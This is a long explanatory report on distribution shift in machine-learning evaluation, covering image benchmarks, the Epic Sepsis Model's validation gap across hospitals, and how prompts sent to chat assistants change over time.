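| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a separate benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
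| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photos | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam animal photos | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data only moved it along the line. This pattern is much more regular than Ben-David and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The theorem only limits how far error can rise, whereas here accuracy fell by a large but predictable amount.

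Pretrained networks followed the same line as the others for satellite images, but a different one for animal photos. Miller and colleagues suspect that pretraining on ImageNet photos, which have varied viewpoints, helps networks handle new camera positions. This benefit would matter less for satellite images because they are taken from overhead.

For some shifts, no line usefully predicts one score from the other. On Camelyon17, the tumor dataset, models that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. The $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise in neighboring pixels varied together, as pixel values do in real images.

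Miller and colleagues do not establish which shifts produce a linear relationship between scores on two test sets. To find out whether the relationship holds for a particular deployment, a developer would have to score several models on labeled examples from that deployment.

### Ranking and failure rate

If models' scores on two test sets fall along a rising line, the models rank in the same order on both, even when every score is lower on the second. This is enough to choose between two models, but not to decide whether either is safe to release.

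Suppose assistant A gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 20,000 test conversations, and assistant B in 1 of every 2,000. In use, both scores drop by 0.45 on the probit scale, which is how far the best CIFAR-10 model fell on the new images. A now fails about once in 3,500 conversations and B about once in 450. A is still safer than B, so a clinic that used the test to choose between them would have chosen correctly. But a regulator with a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations would have approved A based on the test, even though its failure rate in use is nearly three times the limit.

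The invented failure rates are not a forecast, because the measured lines do not extend to failure rates that low. Even the best CIFAR-10 model made errors on 1.6% of the old images. But the results suggest that low failure rates are especially fragile. That model lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, the least of the six in the table above, but its errors nearly tripled, while the older random-features method lost 12.5 points and its errors less than doubled. A safety limit concerns the number of failures, which can grow by a larger factor for better models even though they lose fewer points.

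Rankings are also less reliable when models have similar scores. A high $R^2$ across models ranging from poor to excellent is little evidence of how two models half a point apart will rank on another test. On the new ImageNet images, the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, although both scored 72.2% after rounding. The tenfold difference between A and B would be much harder to reverse.

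### When mislabeled data reverse the ranking

In some conditions the line slopes downward, so models with higher test scores do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces this to a combination of wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which are parts of the input irrelevant to the task.

If a photo of a bridge is labeled "airport", a model can fit that label only by using something other than the bridge, such as the color of the surrounding fields. A model that fits many wrong labels comes to depend on many irrelevant details. This may reduce its accuracy only slightly on familiar data, but a shift that changes those details can lead it to wrong answers.

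Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Consider an example that the classifier correctly puts in the positive class. Under their conditions, a random shift in the nuisance features flips the answer with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest absolute weights it gives them. On average, the shift opposes those weights with strength $\gamma$, and it varies by $\sigma$. $C$ is the classifier's largest score for a positive example. If the other quantities stay fixed, using more nuisance features makes an error more likely. In a simulation with noisy labels, extra training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it after the shift.

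The team also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images. They selected the training images so that regions were associated with particular labels, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on the WILDS test images. Without the wrong labels, the relation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that had not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

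This was a severe test: the data had far more noise than a careful developer would accept, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between region and label. In a similar experiment with colored digits, the relation stayed positive when there was little noise. The relation can therefore reverse for models that memorize badly labeled data, but these experiments are not evidence that this is common.

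Models that score higher on one test set can also score higher on a second set overall but lower on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding subsets where the trend reverses in this way. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models in one setting, then looked for examples from another that the most accurate models often got wrong. The examples in the resulting groups shared recognizable content, so they were more than a random collection of hard cases. Because the method searches for reversals, we can't tell from its results how often they would appear in groups chosen in advance. But a developer who picks the model with the best average score could be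 picking a worse one for some users.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models with the same test score can perform differently after a shift, even though a line relating scores before and after the shift would predict the same result for both. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Nothing in such a procedure favors the models that also behave well elsewhere.

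In one experiment, researchers trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers then used stress tests, which are test sets designed to probe a particular behavior. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

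A larger network pretrained on far more images was more accurate but had the same problem. Across 30 versions, its accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On images with very low contrast, it averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The standard deviation for the ResNet-50s there was 0.2 points, so the effect of the seed depends on the shift. These results are compatible with the lines Miller and colleagues fitted. A scatter of a point or two barely affects the fit across models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, but it accounts for the whole difference between models that tied on the original test.

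A safety result therefore applies to one trained model, not to the training procedure that produced it. If a company retrains its model with a new seed and repeats only the held-out test, the new model could get the same score but handle blurred or dark images worse. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behavior an application requires.

### Recent results for tables and language models

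Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many data tables. Given a new table with some labeled rows, they predict the labels of other rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with distribution shifts. The tasks were to predict loan repayment, voter turnout and high lead levels in children's blood.

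The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reported drops ranged from 0.003 for turnout, where models trained on other US regions had to predict for the South, to 0.060 for blood lead, where the shift was in household poverty. Models that scored higher on familiar data also tended to score higher after the shift.

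This is modest support for a stable ranking, since each dataset had at most nine models. Turnout had only seven, because two were too expensive to run. On loan repayment, the familiar scores all lay between 0.70 and 0.74, and two models from the middle of that range scored highest after the shift. The familiar test had only 278 rows, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03 and the original order may have been partly chance. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting that every model did worse after every shift but also that some did slightly better.

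Loza and colleagues describe the change in the loan data as label shift, but label shift alone cannot explain a lower ROC-AUC, because ROC-AUC does not depend on how common each outcome is. If only the proportion of borrowers who repay had changed, the score would stay the same apart from chance. A real drop would mean that the kinds of borrowers who repay or default had changed too.

One simple way to create a shift for language models is to reword the test questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They kept the answer options and their order the same, then tested 34 models. The models' ranking stayed relatively stable, but their accuracy fell significantly.

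The stable ranking is not very surprising, because the models' average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%. Most pairs of models were therefore far apart, and the bottom six were already at the level of guessing. The fall in accuracy is more informative because paraphrasing the questions is such a mild change. This fall may have a different cause from the one on the new ImageNet photos, since published test questions can appear in a language model's training data, and a paraphrase removes any benefit from having seen the exact wording. The models tested were of the GPT-4o mini generation or older, so the fall may be larger or smaller for current models.

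Rewording can change the ranking of models whose scores are closer together. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) compares seven small language models on eight tasks, using 20 variations of each question. On one task, the smaller of two Qwen models scored higher on the original questions, as did the smaller of two Gemma models. On the varied questions, the larger model scored higher in both families.

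## The Epic Sepsis Model in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, offers them a model to warn staff sooner. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose, staff get an alert.

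Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that 170 customers, representing hundreds of US hospitals, were using the model by 2021 (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

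Epic's documentation listed an area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it.

### The test at the University of Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

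The hospital used a score of 6 as its threshold, within the range Epic suggested. The table shows the results at that threshold, with the remaining counts calculated from the published ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised none in 83% of hospitalizations without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12% of alerts were correct (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

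The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, and to 60% of the 1,709 it missed.

### Why the two scores differ

One cause was the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. The Michigan team instead combined federal surveillance criteria with a second rule that required both diagnosis codes and signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

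Epic and the Michigan team also dated the onset of sepsis differently. Epic dated it to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used its own criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Predictions made late can make a model look better than it is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that clinicians already suspect sepsis by the time a patient receives treatment for it. A model can therefore score well by detecting clinicians' suspicions, which does not help them.

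Finally, the patients and their care were different. Michigan's main hospital is a large academic center that takes complicated cases, and the test came at least three years after Epic's data ended.

Only the differences in patients and clinical practice are distribution shift in the strict sense. The difference in definitions concerns what the model was supposed to predict. It resembles concept shift because the same record gets a different right answer, but neither the patients nor the disease had changed. If Epic had relabeled its original records using Michigan's definition, this part of the gap would have appeared at the original hospitals. Timing is partly distribution shift, because how soon doctors act varies between hospitals, and partly a choice of evaluation method, because researchers decide whether to count a score that arrives after a doctor has acted.

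Comparing 0.63 with Epic's range cannot show how much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, the timing or the patients, because all three changed at once. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating such effects in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, though they studied the second version of the model. They collected its scores for 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians.

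With the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC of 0.89 was for Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and it fell to 0.75 when only patients admitted through the emergency department were counted. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are easier to tell apart from those with sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis, also gave 0.75. Each cause can therefore produce a large gap by itself, although these figures do not explain the Michigan result.

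### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the Michigan analysis had ignored the tuning required before a hospital uses the model. It also said the threshold was relatively low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. Epic denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its full formula and accuracy measurements.

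The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but the threshold cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on it. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already 67%. Tuning could not have changed the weights in the formula either, since the first version's coefficients were static, according to Dutta and colleagues.

Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This is evidence about patient outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. Alerts might help patients by making staff more vigilant even if the model ranks patients' risk poorly, but the association could also come from other changes in care.

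Singh and Epic disagreed less about how to define sepsis than the headlines suggested. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that defining sepsis by billing codes was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

### How the sepsis rate changes the value of an alert

Suppose a second hospital differs from Michigan only by label shift, in that it has less sepsis. As with the flu test in January and June, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the positive predictive value changes with the sepsis rate $\pi$:

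$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

Among 10,000 patients with a sepsis rate of 7%, 700 have sepsis, and 33% of them, or 231, trigger an alert. Of the other 9,300, 17%, or 1,581, trigger a false alert. The predictive value, or the share of alerts that are correct, is 231/1,812, or 12.7%. Michigan's figure was slightly lower because its exact sepsis rate was 6.6%.

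At a sepsis rate of 3%, the model detects 99 of 300 cases and raises 1,649 false alarms. The positive predictive value falls to 99/1,748, about 6%. Staff would respond to almost as many alerts as before but find fewer than half as many cases.

Real hospitals differ in more than their sepsis rates. Lyons and colleagues studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. According to the University of Michigan IHPI article *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. Label shift alone would have left the AUC unchanged, but the researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

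Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's figures for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. At the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. Between those extremes, the AUC did not fall steadily as the sepsis rate rose. It was 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% but 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5%. The evidence for a link with the sepsis rate therefore comes largely from the two hospitals with the highest rates, which may have been unusual in other ways.

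Differences between patients can even reverse the result of the label-shift calculation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), tested the second version at three Massachusetts hospitals. Only 0.7% of hospitalizations of patients under 34 involved sepsis, compared with 7.0% for those over 69. Yet alerts were correct more often for the younger group (23%) than for the older group (14%), because the model gave false alarms for fewer than 1% of younger patients without sepsis but for 32% of older ones. We would expect the opposite from the sepsis rates alone. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in false alarms is too large to be chance.

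### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, allowed hospitals to retrain the model on their own records, and adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 others still used the old one.

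Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate (%) | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Correct alerts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1 | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
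| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4 | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5 | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8 | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures held up well. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than the new version's at every site. But even with a good AUC, a threshold chosen at one site may not work at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

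The test also left out many patients who developed sepsis quickly. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The number of patients without a reliable early score therefore depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts.

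The new alerts may also have influenced the outcomes they were judged against, because doctors were already receiving them. A case counts as Sepsis-3 only if a doctor orders antibiotics and a culture. An alert can prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, and all four sites had previously used alerts from the old version.

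Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem because their hospitals ran the model silently. They did not retrain it locally, and still got an AUC of 0.86. But they calculated that figure with the usual method, which uses one score per hospitalization. For a patient with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for anyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. The method therefore ignores any false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered before those eight hours.

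When the researchers instead checked, for each hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six by the usual method. The patients, the model and the definition of sepsis were the same in both analyses. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, though it depends on the time windows the researchers chose. At the four systems in the table, where the model was trained locally, a similar analysis with a 12-hour window gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

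### Other predictors from the same company

Patel and colleagues compared several of Epic's tools with the company's own figures. Their sepsis result covers only the first version.

| Tool | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC from outside tests | Test groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
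| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Some of the gaps reflect the choice of patients. Two of the three end-of-life tests covered only cancer patients and gave 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered older adults more generally and gave 0.82, still below Epic's figure.

The Deterioration Index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, held up best. Its performance still varied widely around its average, from 0.63 in a group of 500 Covid patients to 0.85 at one of seven hospitals in a study of surgical patients. A hospital that relied on the average could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the index would work for its own patients.

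## How much the prompts sent to chat assistants change

A chat assistant accepts any text from anyone, so its inputs can change in far more ways than those of the sepsis model, which reads the same kinds of entries from every patient's record. Most of the evidence on how much these inputs change comes from companies that classify samples of real conversations with their products. Outsiders cannot check most of their figures because the conversations are private.

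### Six months of requests to Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from its English-language interface, 175,061 in total. To approximate a group of new users, they left out everyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the conversations into nine kinds of request.

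The table compares average shares in the first and last ten days. Information lookup means a simple factual question, and information gathering means more complex research. The last column is the later share divided by the earlier one, which is the importance weight for applying April test results to September.

| Kind of request | First ten days (%) | Last ten days (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
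| Information lookup | 62.4 | 49.2 | 0.8 |
| Information gathering | 12.7 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Text generation | 6.1 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| Website navigation | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| The other five kinds together | 13.5 | 18.3 | 1.4 |

About one conversation in six would have to become a different kind of request to turn the first mix into the last. This is a large change for six months, but it might barely affect a test result. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of text-generation requests and 0.2% of everything else. The change in mix would raise its overall failure rate from 0.25% to 0.29%. If the failure rate for each kind of request stayed the same, the new mix could multiply the overall rate by at most 1.9, and that would happen only if every failure came from text generation.

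The failure rate within each row may have changed, though. Users sent about 50% more messages per conversation by the end of the same period, and an assistant may fail at a different rate in longer conversations.

### Individual habits and new users

Hicke and Tomlinson also examined whether people changed how they used the chatbot. They collected the conversation histories of 11,905 users over the six months, with about 250 for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and about 250 who were active for longer. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

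Individual users barely changed how they used the chatbot. Their sentences grew 6–10% longer, while the average across the whole population grew about three times as much. Moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the population average rose. People who became heavy users differed from light users from the start.

The population changed because later newcomers behaved differently from earlier ones. The sampling method could have produced part of this trend, because everyone in the early April sample was new, while the September sample also included people with months of use, who tend to be heavy users. To check, Hicke and Tomlinson took only the people active on one to four days and grouped them by start date. The later starters still differed from the earlier ones in the same direction as the population trend.

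A developer who tracks only long-standing users could therefore see almost no change while the overall traffic shifts. But the finding concerns averages, and Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that if some users moved toward research and others away from it, these changes would cancel out.

OpenAI's data suggest that the messages people send to ChatGPT can change considerably within a year. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. They attribute this mainly to changes within each group of users who signed up in the same period, rather than to the arrival of different users.

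Both findings could be right, because a cohort's mix of messages can change even if each person in it keeps asking for the same kinds of things. In a cohort of two people, one might send ten work messages a day and the other ten personal ones. If the second person starts sending 30, the personal share rises from 50% to 75%. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson gave each of a user's active days equal weight. The two studies also covered different products and classified requests differently.

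Other studies suggest that users' habits persist but can change. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks is cumulative, so it would grow even if people tried each new task once and then returned to their favorites. On Bing Copilot, the number of different kinds of request and subject in each quarter of a user's history fell by 10–30%.

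*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured the spread of topics in each person's conversations using Shannon diversity, which can fall as well as rise and is highest when conversations are spread evenly over many topics. Topic diversity increased steadily among participants, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They also turned to ChatGPT more often about health and mental health.

### Trends at ChatGPT and Claude

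Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by topic. More recently, Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) compared conversations on the Claude.ai chat service from November 2025 with those from February 2026. The table gives the main changes, with weights calculated as before.

| Service and period | Category | Start (%) | End (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to July 2025 | Practical guidance | 29 | 29 | 1.0 |
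| | Writing | 36 | 24 | 0.7 |
| | Seeking information | 14 | 24 | 1.7 |
| | Technical help | 12 | 5 | 0.4 |
| | Images and other media | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 to June 2025 | Not related to work | 53 | 73 | 1.4 |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Personal use | 35 | 42 | 1.2 |
| | Coursework | 19 | 12 | 0.6 |

A type of message can become a smaller share of traffic and still produce more failures. Work messages fell from 47% to 27% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic, but their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. If the failure rate on work messages had stayed the same, the number of failures would also have more than tripled.

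A task's share of prompts can also fall because people have moved the task to another product. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this has happened with technical help, as programmers increasingly use OpenAI's models through other software. Anthropic reports that coding is moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which tracks ChatGPT use up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. A test set with the same mix of prompts would give these uses too little weight for a model that also runs in those other products.

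In Anthropic's comparison, almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in an earlier sample, so the tasks had changed mainly in frequency. A test that covered the earlier tasks would therefore cover almost all the later ones, but it could still miss new kinds of input within a task. For example, people may keep asking for help debugging programs but start using a language or library that no test included.

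The mix of users is still changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses followed past trends, while people over 35 sent a growing share of messages. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. An English-only test would leave out most of what these users type, even if its topics matched theirs.

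### Drift, cycles and step changes

Some of these changes are gradual, such as the growing share of older users, while others repeat on a schedule. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. This difference is about twice as large as the rise in personal use between November and February. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16.

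Cycles can look like trends when researchers compare short samples. Anthropic's February sample covered about a week, and the company attributes part of the fall in coursework to students in some countries being on winter break. A tester can allow for cycles by sampling throughout the year. A sample from May alone would contain few tax questions, which surge in April, so it would give only a loose bound on failures in those conversations.

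The mix of prompts can change abruptly when the developer changes the product. After OpenAI added new image generation to ChatGPT, the share of messages about images and other media spiked in April 2025, then settled at a higher level than before. A second image release followed in April 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a share of 7.8% since that release, slightly above the 7% of July 2025. The second release may have had a smaller lasting effect, although the newer figure also covers a subscription plan that the earlier study did not.

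A new product can also change how people make a familiar request. In Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works with less supervision, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. A model that does well when users correct it along the way might do worse when it receives only one prompt.

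Opening a service in a new country can also abruptly change the prompts it receives. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% of the Brazilian sample but were not among the 15 largest topics in any other country. The paper treats such differences as descriptions of its sample, not of whole populations. Still, a developer that had tested only on Indian traffic would have little evidence about a common use in Brazil.

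Drift and step changes need different tests. A tester can often handle drift by sampling recent traffic or reweighting old results, since most inputs are of familiar kinds. Reweighting cannot help with inputs that did not exist before a launch. For example, a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations to each prompt, and an email connector adds users' messages, including any that strangers wrote to mislead the model. But the developer knows the launch date, so it can write tests in advance and release the feature to a few users first.

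Usage data often mixes the two kinds of change. An earlier Anthropic report describes eight months in which usage changed while models improved, new features were added and the group of users broadened. Because all three changed at once, the usage shares alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### Whom WildChat represents

Companies keep their chat logs private, so outside researchers often rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through the website Hugging Face in return for permission to share what they typed. Researchers have used WildChat to study users, train models and build benchmarks.

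Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M, a recent version of WildChat, with their Bing Copilot data and concluded that WildChat does not represent typical users. Overall, its users most closely resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations but 5.1% of Bing Copilot ones. For creative writing, the figures were 21.6% and 3.5%, and for travel, 0.6% and 3.2%. Information gathering became more common on Bing Copilot but fell by half in WildChat, from 22.7% to 11.3%, over a longer period starting in March 2023.

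WildChat also contains a lot of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. By this definition, 39% of the dataset was templated. The most common template, which appeared 200,698 times, was an instruction to play a character in a gaming group's chat. Others were requests to extract names from financial text or translate recipes. Hicke and Tomlinson left out conversations after September 2024 because most of the templated ones came from that period.

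Studies that include the later months may count scripted conversations as human use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyzes WildChat's Australian conversations, reports that one topic grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. It concludes that people had broadened their use toward conversational and personal topics. But conversations in its "greetings and chitchat" category averaged only 1.05 turns, a length more typical of scripts than of people making small talk.

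A safety test drawn from WildChat would contain more programming and fiction than a typical assistant handles, and many of its trials would not be independent because many conversations share a template. If the template alone determined whether a model failed, the 200,698 conversations from the most common template would count as a single trial.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of prompts

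Comparing topic shares requires someone to choose the topics. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, instead relied mainly on MAUVE, a score from earlier research on how closely machine-written text resembles human text. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Take 1,000 prompts from each set and convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
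2. Group similar embeddings into clusters, and find the share of each set that falls into each cluster. Call the two lists of shares $P$ and $Q$.
3. Form mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Measure how far $P$ and $Q$ are from each mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/R_i)$, which is zero when the shares match.
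4. Plot the points below, where $c$ is a fixed scaling constant, and take the area under the curve.

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

The mixtures are necessary because the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ directly is infinite if some cluster contains prompts from $P$ but none from $Q$. MAUVE is 1 when the two sets match, since every divergence is then zero, and close to 0 when they have no cluster in common. The score depends on the embeddings and the clusters, so it is better for comparing pairs of sets within one study than as an absolute measure of distance.

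### What the 73% loss rate means

Seegmiller and Preum used an earlier version of WildChat, with conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, to test whether changes in prompts affect performance. They divided the English prompts in three ways: into 12 consecutive periods of equal size, into eight user groups based on when users first appeared and how much they wrote, and into nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 192 pairings of training prompts with different test prompts.

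The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on prompts and replies from 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. Each comparison paired a fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the target period, group or place. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to oracle (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
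|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

Two random samples of WildChat prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96, so all three differences were much larger than chance would produce. The paper's headline "73% average loss" is the average of the three loss rates in the table, so it measures how often the models lost head-to-head comparisons, not how much the quality of their answers fell. A model could lose every comparison and still answer well if the oracle's replies were always slightly better.

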